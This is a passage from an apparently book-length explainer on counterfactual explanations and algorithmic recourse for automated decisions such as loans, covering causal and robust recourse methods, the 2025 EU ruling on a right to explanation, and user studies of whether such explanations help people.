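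Understanding an explanation is easier than acting on it. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people could use counterfactuals to reverse a decision. Online participants played college career counsellors whose students had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable and earned a larger bonus if the student could reapply successfully sooner. The program that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable, just as a bank has none about an applicant's family commitments.

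In one experiment, participants saw either two counterfactuals or a list of the skills ranked by importance. The new applications succeeded 88.1% of the time with two counterfactuals and 72.3% with the list. The table shows the average number of semesters the successful plans took.

| Timetable | Two counterfactuals | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Both counterfactuals possible in two semesters | 2.00 | 2.01 |
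| Only one possible in two semesters | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Both need three semesters | 2.95 | 2.36 |

When one of the two counterfactuals fit the timetable, participants tended to find it and follow it. When neither fit, most of the successful plans took three semesters, even though a two-semester solution always existed. Some participants said they felt they had to follow one of the two suggestions. The ranked list gave them less precise advice but left them freer to work around the timetable. Even so, 75% of participants preferred the counterfactuals.

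A second option thus helps if it fits the person's circumstances, but two options may still leave out the one that does. The averages for the ranked list are slightly too favorable because they exclude failures, which were more frequent with the list. The researchers didn't directly compare one counterfactual with two. In an earlier experiment, a single counterfactual had about the same success rate as the list, which suggests that adding a second one raised the success rate. But this comparison is uncertain because the list's success rate was 79.2% in one experiment and 72.3% in another.

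Seven combinations of stars would have been enough for each student, so a longer list could have included a faster one. Upadhyay and colleagues showed only two because institutions don't want to reveal their rules. Even two could reveal our bank's rule. An applicant who knows that the rule is linear, and that an income of 50 or savings of 15 would have been just enough, can recover the whole decision boundary by drawing a line through those two points. A rule with more features would take more counterfactuals to reconstruct.

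Variety may not help people learn how a system works. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports that people learned more about a system when the counterfactuals for several similar cases all changed the same features. Participants saw explanations of several decisions rather than several explanations of one decision, so the result doesn't contradict Bove and colleagues. But it suggests that a set of counterfactuals that changes different features for every applicant could make the model's general behaviour harder to see.

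### Summarising a set

If people have trouble with a long list of counterfactuals, a program can summarise it. For example, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposes turning the list into scores for how important each feature is to changing the decision. These scores often disagree with LIME and SHAP. On two datasets, the researchers found more counterfactuals by changing only the features outside LIME's or SHAP's top three than by changing any one of the top three. The scores also depend on how the program finds the counterfactuals, since DiCE and Wachter's method gave different rankings.

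A language model can instead describe the set in words. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) gave GPT-4o sets of one, three or five counterfactuals from DiCE for people with a predicted income below $50,000. GPT-4o listed the apparent reasons for the prediction, wrote code to count how many counterfactuals supported each reason, and wrote advice in plain language.

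To test the advice, Fredes and Vitrià asked GPT-4o to construct a new counterfactual from it, without showing it the original set. With their simplest prompts, the classifier gave the desired prediction for 86% of the new counterfactuals when the advice came from one original counterfactual, 84% when it came from three and 93% when it came from five. They didn't check how often GPT-4o would have succeeded without advice, which matters because the model could easily have inferred that a degree and a professional job go with a higher income. They also didn't test the summaries with people.

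Their main example, a married 41-year-old man in a blue-collar job, shows how a summary can lose what makes a diverse set of counterfactuals valuable. Three of his five counterfactuals gave him more education, and another made him a divorced professional. The fifth changed only his sex, which means the classifier would have predicted a higher income for a woman with the same record. GPT-4o's list of reasons covered education, marital status, type of employer, occupation and working hours, but not sex.

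## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can follow

The statement "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan" doesn't explain how the applicant could reach that income. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) treats this as a separate problem. It defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on, such as income, rather than age or marital status.

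### Changes a person can make

"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" describes a method that starts from a list of the changes each person could make. For example, age can't change, a PhD can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. An integer-programming solver then finds the easiest permitted changes that would reverse a linear classifier's decision, or proves that no permitted changes would.

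Our applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5, in thousands of pounds. Suppose they could raise their income to at most 40 and their savings to at most 9. Their best score would be 40/10 + 9/5 − 6 = −0.2, so they would have no recourse.

To compare the cost of recourse between people, Ustun and colleagues measure it in percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained a series of models, each penalized more heavily than the last for using many features. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. They lost it because of a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. If the feature recorded only recent defaults, these people could regain recourse.

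A permitted change can still be absurd as advice. For one 28-year-old, the listed changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which the classifier accepts but no lender would recommend.

### Hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that counterfactual advice assumes a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But people raise their income through actions such as finding a better-paid job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and these have different side effects. Suppose an explanation mentions only income, but the lender also looks at how long applicants have been in their current job. Someone who changes jobs to reach the recommended income goes back to zero on that feature, and the lender may refuse them again. Someone who waits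 for a raise improves on both features and needs a smaller increase than the explanation stated.

A second assumption is that the usual distance weights reflect the effort a change takes, but these weights depend on how much features vary among other customers. If an applicant needs either a raise or six more months in the job, and the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they may as well wait. The effort also differs from person to person.

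The advice also depends on the model staying the same and on further change in the same direction continuing to help. A model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long ends up worse off. Some decisions also involve more than a yes or no, so a counterfactual may lead to a loan at an interest rate the applicant would never accept.

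A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

### From counterfactual points to interventions

The side effects, at least, are something a structural causal model can represent. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore stop looking for the nearest point with a better outcome and look for the cheapest intervention that leads to one:

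minimise cost(A), subject to f(x_A) ≥ 0

Here A is a set of interventions, x_A is the applicant's features after A has had all its effects, and f is the bank's score. In one of their examples, people save 30% of their salary. Let us give our applicant the same habit:

savings = 0.3 × income − 4

The −4 is this applicant's background factor, which makes the equation match the real savings of 5. If we put the equation into the bank's rule, the score becomes

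income/10 + (0.3 × income − 4)/5 − 6 = 0.16 × income − 6.8

which reaches 0 at an income of 42.5. By then savings have grown to 8.75. The calculation that held savings at 5 demanded an income of 50, so it asked for a raise of 20 where 12.5 would do.

With the median absolute deviations we used earlier, 10 for income and 4 for savings, the point (42.5, 8.75) is 2.19 from the factual and (50, 5) is 2 from it, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would not return (42.5, 8.75). But the applicant only has to work for the raise to reach that point, a change of 1.25 on the same scale, and the extra savings follow from the higher income.

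Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a higher predicted rice yield and learn that the model would have predicted one for a paddy at a higher altitude. But moving 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the prediction may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, advice taken directly from a counterfactual is reliable only if the features a person changes don't affect other features.

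A causal model also distinguishes what a person can change directly from what can change as a result. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when they pay off debts. A method that treats features as independent has to either forbid any change to the score or model it as something people can set directly.

Karimi and colleagues measured how much this matters for 50 people in a German dataset whom a model had marked as bad credit risks. Following the older approach's advice required 39% more effort on average than following theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the older approach recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. However, they estimated the causal equations from the data and assumed they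 were true, so these figures show how much causal knowledge helps when it is correct.

### When the causal equation is wrong

We can't tell from our applicant's own record whether the savings equation is right, because every equation in this table gives savings of 5 at an income of 30.

| True equation for savings | Savings at income 42.5 | Score at income 42.5 | Income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
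| 0.3 × income − 4 | 8.75 | 0 | 42.5 |
| 0.2 × income − 1 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 44.3 |
| 5, whatever the income | 5 | −0.75 | 50 |
| 8 − 0.1 × income | 3.75 | −1 | 55 |

An applicant who trusts the first equation and raises their income to 42.5 will be refused again if any of the other equations is true. If each extra pound of income reduced savings by 50p or more, no raise would be enough.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant who earns 1 and spends 0.5 would need a raise of 0.5 if their spending stayed the same. If they spend a share α of any extra income, they need a raise of 1/(2(1 − α)). That is 1 if they spend half of the extra income and 2.5 if they spend 80%, and no raise is enough if they spend all of it.

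With data on many customers, the bank could estimate the equation. But Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. A construction by Plečko and colleagues shows why. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 1, and some people take a course. Without the course, scores follow a bell curve centred on 0. In one possible world, the course adds 1 to everyone's score. In another, a person who would have scored u without the course scores 1 − u with it, so the course helps weak students and harms the strongest. Both worlds produce the same data. Scores average 0 among people who skip the course and 1 among people who take it, with the same spread. Even with a randomised trial, nobody could tell the two worlds apart. Yet a person who would score 0.5 without the course would pass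 with 1.5 after taking it in the first world, but would still score 0.5 and fail in the second.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two methods for when the true equations are unknown. The first averages over many plausible equations, and the second uses the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Both give the applicant a probability of success instead of a guarantee.

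Plečko and colleagues also point out that even if the equations are right, Pearl's method can go wrong because it infers a person's background factors and assumes they stay the same. A student who retakes a failed exam two weeks later has the same ability but may have slept a different amount. If our applicant had an unexpected bill of 1, then at an income of 42.5 they would have savings of 7.75 and a score of −0.2. Plečko and colleagues propose collecting data on the same people before and after they act to measure how much such factors change. These data would also help distinguish the two worlds in the course example.

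Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data can't show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce their debt or their debt prevents them from saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each assumption fails if the other is true. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort but works either way.

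Li and colleagues' method looks for one action that succeeds under every causal graph consistent with the data. As the number of possible graphs grows, such an action may not exist, so they also tried accepting actions that succeed under only some of them. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, this increased the number who received advice from 341 to 436, but the number whose advice worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate dropped from 74% to 42% because the looser search also gave advice that was easier to follow but less reliable to people for whom the stricter search could find an action. A bank could avoid much of this loss by relaxing the requirement only for people who would otherwise get no advice.

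### Getting accepted without improving

Our applicant could also borrow £10,000 from a relative, show savings of 15 and get the loan, but they would be no more likely to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes between acceptance, a change in the decision, and improvement, a change in what the model is trying to predict. In its main example, a hospital uses a model to estimate whether visitors have Covid and admits only those at low risk. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and be admitted while still infected, whereas vaccination would reduce the actual risk.

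The causal method of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera doesn't prevent this, because it models how features affect each other but leaves out the outcome the model predicts. König and colleagues tested it and ordinary counterfactual explanations on simulated data with known causal equations. In the three settings where gaming was possible and took little effort, almost nobody who followed the advice improved. For programmers looking for a job, both methods only recommended polishing their profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for instance by uploading more changes. In the setting where every feature was a real cause of the outcome, the causal method did better, but only about half of the people improved, because it aimed for a predicted probability of just 0.5.

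ICR instead looks for the cheapest action that gives a high enough probability of improvement, γ. It told the programmers to get a degree or gain experience. The employer still has to recognise the improvement, and König and colleagues prove that this follows if the model's scores stay accurate after people act. Suppose the employer accepts scores above a threshold t, and let η be the probability of acceptance. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average score, which equals γ, can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Therefore

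η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

Following ICR's recommendations takes more effort, since earning a degree takes years and tidying a profile takes an afternoon. ICR also requires causal knowledge about the outcome as well as the features, and it isn't obvious what the outcome is for something as vague as being a good employee. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified against a model whose purpose is objectionable, and that ICR doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision, for example because a model associates their country of origin with Covid.

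### Retrained models

A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so it has no margin for error. If the bank makes its rule even slightly stricter while our applicant is working towards an income of 50, it will refuse them again.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR that prepares for the worst. It sets limits on how far the model's weights could shift and then repeats two steps:

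1. Find the shift within those limits that does most damage to the current recommendation.
2. Adjust the recommendation so that it does better under that shift, while keeping the cost down.

Suppose the bank might reduce the weights on income and savings by up to 10%. To guard against the full reduction, an applicant with savings of 5 would need 0.09 × income + 0.18 × 5 − 6 to reach 0, which takes an income of 56.7. The required raise grows by a third, from 20 to 26.7.

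Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju tested ROAR on lending and education data, where the models changed because of corrected records, the passage of time or a move to another region. They report that 67% to 100% of its recommendations still led to the desired prediction after the model changed, a much higher share than with earlier methods. They also report that the recommended changes weren't substantially harder to make, and prove an upper limit on the added difficulty.

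Other studies have found that ROAR asks for much larger changes. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which studies people who carry out advice imprecisely, compared ROAR with its own method. ROAR changed at least half of the features, and its recommendations were up to 30 times as far from a person's original data as the other method's. With a neural network, ROAR's average recommendation could be further from the original data than the two most different people in the dataset are from each other. When researchers repeated ROAR's original experiments for *RecourseBench* (2026), 36 of 72 measurements came within 15% of the published values. The results for validity mostly matched, but those for the size of the changes often didn't. The claim that ROAR's recommendations are robust therefore seems better supported than the claim that they require only small changes.

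The bank could instead bear the risk that the model changes. As Barocas and colleagues note, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has changed since. This doesn't require the applicant to make larger changes. But König and colleagues object that if the advice doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, the promise commits the bank to lending to people it expects to default. The promise is easier to keep when the advice makes people better borrowers, since any accurate model should then approve them.

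### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can fail even if neither the world nor the data has changed. A bank that retrains its model on the same data may get one that is just as accurate overall but reaches different decisions on some applicants. In experiments by König and colleagues, such models rarely accepted applicants who had followed advice from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, whereas acceptance rates for improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) hardly changed.

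Suppose the bank could equally well have used this rule:

score = income/20 + savings/2.5 − 5.5

Our applicant scores −2 under both rules. With an income of 50 and savings of 5, they would score exactly 0 under the original rule but −1 under this one. An income of 43.3 and savings of 8.3 would satisfy both. Satisfying both rules increases the weighted distance from 2 to 2.17, or about 8%. The increase is small because the two rules broadly agree. If one of them penalised savings, the increase could be far larger.

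Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, sets a budget for the applicant and looks for the change within it that does best under the least favourable model. The method works like a game with many rounds, in which one player proposes a change and the other puts more weight on the models that score it worst. Unlike ROAR, it doesn't require the models to have similar weights, and it can handle a mixture of neural networks and decision trees. In tests on one synthetic and five real datasets, it often found changes that worked under every model. Larger budgets generally helped, while a more varied set of models could reduce success substantially. With a budget of 2, our applicant couldn't satisfy both of the bank's possible rules.

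Counterfactuals stay valid more easily when the differences between models are much smaller. *RecourseBench* also includes SNS, a method that looks for counterfactuals whose neighbours get the same favourable decision. On German credit data, none of its counterfactuals became invalid when the model was retrained with one case left out, as in the original study.

### Applicants who compete for the same places

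Universities have a limited number of places, and a bank may have a limited amount to lend. Suppose our bank has ten loans to give. Eight applicants score above 0 and two score exactly 0, so the cut-off is 0. The bank tells six refused applicants how to reach 0, and all of them do it. Now eight people are tied for the last two loans. The scoring rule hasn't changed, but if the bank draws lots, each of the eight has a 25% chance, including the two who would have got a loan without the advice.

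*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing whom to advise, and what score each person should aim for, by anticipating how their efforts will move the cut-off. On four real and two synthetic datasets, this significantly improved people's chances compared with advice that aimed at the original cut-off. Giving each person their own target achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. When a low or medium success rate was enough, a single target for everyone was usually the better trade-off.

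To be more certain of approval, people therefore have to aim further past the old cut-off, and some get no advice because the method predicts that their effort wouldn't be worthwhile. Better advice also can't create more loans. If the bank has only ten to give, every refused applicant who later succeeds takes a loan that someone else would have received. That may be good if the advice makes people more creditworthy, since the bank ends up with better borrowers. If it only teaches them to game the score, the result of six people's considerable effort is that two others who were certain of a loan now have only a chance of getting one.

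### Easier recourse for some groups

The methods so far assume that the bank wants its advice to be fair and useful. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a dishonest bank could exploit the local optima in which gradient searches can get stuck. The bank can train its model so that searches starting from men's and women's real records get stuck equally far away on average. An auditor who compares these average distances would then see no difference. But the same training also makes the search end at a counterfactual much closer to a man if the bank slightly alters his record first, for example by changing his age by half a year.

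Slack and colleagues trained such models on data about loans and violent crime. After the alteration, the changes recommended to the favoured group were between two and 20 times smaller, and the models lost no accuracy. The trick worked against Wachter's method, DiCE and two other methods.

The searches were harder to manipulate when they started from a slightly random point, when they could change fewer features, and when the model was simpler. But allowing fewer features to change can make the nearest counterfactual more distant, and a simpler model may be less accurate. An exact solver can't get stuck in this way, so if the model is small enough, an auditor could also use one to check a sample of cases.

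Recourse can be unequal even when no one is dishonest. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35, to imitate lenders who have few records of young borrowers. Each model approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the model trained on all ages and 0.66 under the model trained only on older people. On the German credit data, the cost of recourse also differed between men and women, even though the model had no information about gender. Ustun and colleagues recommend checking recourse on the people a model will be used for.

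In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) try to correct such differences in the explanations themselves. In their example, a bank tells one person to earn 10,000 more and another with similar finances to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Their method learns by trial and error to produce counterfactuals that work equally often for different groups, offer them a similar number of options, and give similar individuals similar advice. On three datasets, they report that the counterfactuals remained plausible and close to the factual. This can correct a search that serves one group badly, but it can't correct the model. If the easiest way for a young adult to get approved is to move a feature by 66 percentiles, no choice of explanation will make approval easier.

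## Legal duties to explain and experiments with people

Whether lenders give refused applicants a counterfactual explanation depends largely on what the law requires them to disclose. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that EU law gave people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that this right exists and mentioned something close to a counterfactual as one way to satisfy it.

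### A refused phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including a score, showed her credit standing was very good. It explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

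CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK then turned to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert said it would include CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information.

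The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of how the company actually used a person's data to reach a specific result. It reasoned that people need the explanation to use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it.

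The judges held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, since neither would be concise and intelligible. But they said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

### What the ruling requires

The ruling allows a national court to accept counterfactuals for this kind of profiling but doesn't require anyone to provide them. Other simple descriptions might also be good enough. The ruling has no rules about how close a counterfactual must be, how many a company should offer or whether the person must be able to make the change.

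A single counterfactual may also explain too little. Under the ruling, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, adds that they must be able to understand how the data were used. If the bank says only "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan", our applicant won't learn that it also looked at savings. A careful lender would probably list the data it used and add counterfactuals to show how they affected the decision.

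A company that objects to explaining a decision because of trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much of it the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This arrangement could also help with checking counterfactuals, because a court that has the bank's formula can test the claim that an income of 50 would have been enough, which our applicant can't do.

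The 2017 claim that no binding right exists is therefore out of date. Much of the doubt arose because the GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself. The judges used the preamble to interpret Article 15, a binding provision.

Wachter and colleagues also objected that any such right would cover few cases, because it would apply only to fully automated decisions with significant effects. This limit remains, although an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA loosened it. Under that judgment, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to get counterfactuals for both good and bad decisions, whether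 or not a human was involved, which is still much more than the GDPR requires.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, including ones that would reword the article on automated decisions and give companies more grounds to refuse requests for access.

### American notices and the EU's AI Act

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a refused applicant can get a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

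The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a linear rule like our bank's, this ranks the factors in the same order as the SHAP weights we calculated earlier, so the main reason in the notice can also change if the average applicant changes.

A notice of this kind can still help someone contest a decision, since it shows which entries in their file to check, but it is much less useful for finding out how large a change they need.

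Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention counterfactuals. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

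According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. People may therefore have to wait before they can make much use of Article 86.

### Predicting what the system will do

Legal duties to explain are based on the assumption that a good explanation will help people understand and contest decisions, but researchers have seldom tested this for counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) cite a review which found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

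A common way to test understanding is to show people some of a system's decisions with explanations, then ask them to predict its decisions in new cases. *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009), by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, reports an early experiment of this type with more than 200 people. Some participants learned why the system had acted as it did, and others why it had not acted differently. The "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. The "why not" explanations, which are closer to counterfactuals, led to poorer understanding, although people still performed adequately.

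Warren and colleagues got a somewhat better result for counterfactuals. They randomly assigned 127 people to three groups and had them test an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants guessed the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another read a causal explanation, such as that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback. The table shows average accuracy over both parts and the total ratings people gave at the end.

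| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was reliably more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in every 40. The causal group wasn't reliably different from either, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the counterfactual form and how much from pointing out a relevant feature.

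In the second part, people got better at questions about gender and about whether the drinker had a full stomach, but not at questions about weight, units or drinking time. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations didn't cause it. It is still a concern for loan decisions, where many of the important features are amounts. People may find "if you had a guarantor" easier to learn from than "if you had earned £50,000".

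Other experiments found no improvement in prediction. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and were using a program that advised them on insulin doses. One group saw rules that contrasted two pieces of advice. For example, a rule might be that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. A second group saw similar past cases, one for each piece of advice, and a third saw no explanation.

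The rules helped people identify which factor determined the advice, but neither kind of explanation helped them predict the advice in new situations. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the alcohol study.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, whose null result is harder to dismiss. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. The study compared no explanation, SHAP weights, ordinary counterfactuals and counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less. After 20 houses with explanations, participants tried to predict the model's valuations of 20 more. None of the explanations reliably improved their predictions.

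The model used ten features, while the insulin program used three and the alcohol app used five. Each counterfactual shows one point where the output changes, so people may need many more to learn a complicated model.

### Liking an explanation and understanding the system

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have learned from it. In the alcohol study, participants found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but counterfactuals didn't make them reliably better at predicting the app's decisions. Compared with the control group, participants given counterfactuals made more accurate predictions, but the increases in satisfaction and trust were too small to be reliable.

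The split was sharper in the insulin experiment, where people who saw the rules felt they understood the program better than people without explanations did, but predicted its advice no better. Across all participants, there was almost no correlation (−0.007) between how well people thought they understood the program and how well they predicted its advice. A company that evaluated its explanations by asking customers whether they understood them could therefore get encouraging answers and learn almost nothing about whether the explanations worked.

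Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on whether people thought automated decisions were just. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A real loan applicant usually sees only one explanation, so experiments that show several side by side may exaggerate how much the style matters.

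People can also draw a false conclusion from a true counterfactual. Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total and found that counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions made people more likely to believe that the features caused the outcome in the real world. A reader of the diabetes network's explanations might conclude that changing their insulin level would lower their actual risk. A warning that AI systems pick up correlations, which need not be causal, reduced the effect.

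### Making better decisions

People who can't predict what a system will do in general may still use its explanations to make better decisions. To test this, van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment with 45 new participants and a program that was right only two thirds of the time. Participants first learned from feedback when the program tended to be wrong, then chose insulin doses themselves. Those who saw explanations followed the program's advice more often than those who didn't, but they made no more correct decisions.

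Cau and Spano (2025) got more encouraging but tentative results in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 people to act as lenders and decide on eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some had no help, some saw an AI model's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four types of explanation. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but those who saw them appeared to make more correct decisions.

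This result had a p-value of 0.015, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They had also predicted that explanations based on feature weights would work best. Their follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals improved decisions mostly when the model was wrong and made almost no difference to accuracy when it was right. If that holds up in a new experiment, counterfactuals helped people catch the model's mistakes, whereas the explanations in the insulin experiment made people more likely to follow the program.

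In the house-price study, among people who could see the model's valuation, those who were also shown ranges made better estimates than those given no explanation. The improvement from ordinary counterfactuals wasn't statistically significant. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are better, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation.

The researchers also treat better estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But people tended to make larger errors on their own than the model did, so anyone who stayed closer to its valuation would probably have done better, whether or not they understood it. Participants who had seen ranges were in fact more willing to let the model decide for them later, at least when they had full information about the house. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether these people would have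 stopped relying on an inaccurate one.

The direction of a counterfactual may matter as well. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl describes an experiment with "upward" counterfactuals, which show how an outcome could have been better. These improved people's performance and their explicit knowledge of the patterns in the data. Kuhl suggests they worked because they matched what people were trying to achieve. The sentence about an income of £50,000 is also an upward counterfactual, but a loan applicant may need years to act on it and can't try again every few seconds.

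### Contesting a decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed that counterfactuals should help people understand, contest and change decisions. Researchers have studied understanding the most. They have also simulated attempts to change a decision, for example by asking online participants to choose courses for imaginary students who wanted an internship. They have hardly tested whether counterfactuals help people contest a decision, though the EU's judges gave this as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

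The closest evidence comes from research on fairness. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which counterfactual explanations helped people notice unfair treatment in particular cases more than other types of explanation did. But noticing that someone else's case looks unfair is different from finding an error in one's own file and persuading a bank to correct it.

The experiments on decisions also don't establish whether explanations encourage or discourage justified complaints. In the insulin study, explanations made people more inclined to accept the system's output, which could discourage such complaints. But there were hints in the loan study that explanations help people catch mistakes, which could encourage justified complaints.

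In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give participants a refusal and a personal file with one wrong entry, and compare how often they find the error when they are also given a counterfactual, a list of principal reasons, or nothing more. The result might depend on where the error is. Suppose the bank has recorded our applicant's savings as 5 when they are 15. The applicant should have got the loan, but the nearest counterfactual mentions only income. An applicant who checks the income, finds it correct and gives up would have been better off without the explanation.

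## Contrastive questions about plans

To find a counterfactual for a loan decision, a program changes the applicant's data and runs the classifier again. A plan contains many actions, and people who question one often accept both the starting situation and the goal. They want to know why the agent does one thing rather than another along the way. (Belle's logical account, as Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) describe it in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, looks for the smallest change to a plan that would achieve a different goal.)

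In automated planning, a task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. Actions usually also have costs, such as time or money. A program called a planner searches for a plan, preferably the one with the lowest total cost.

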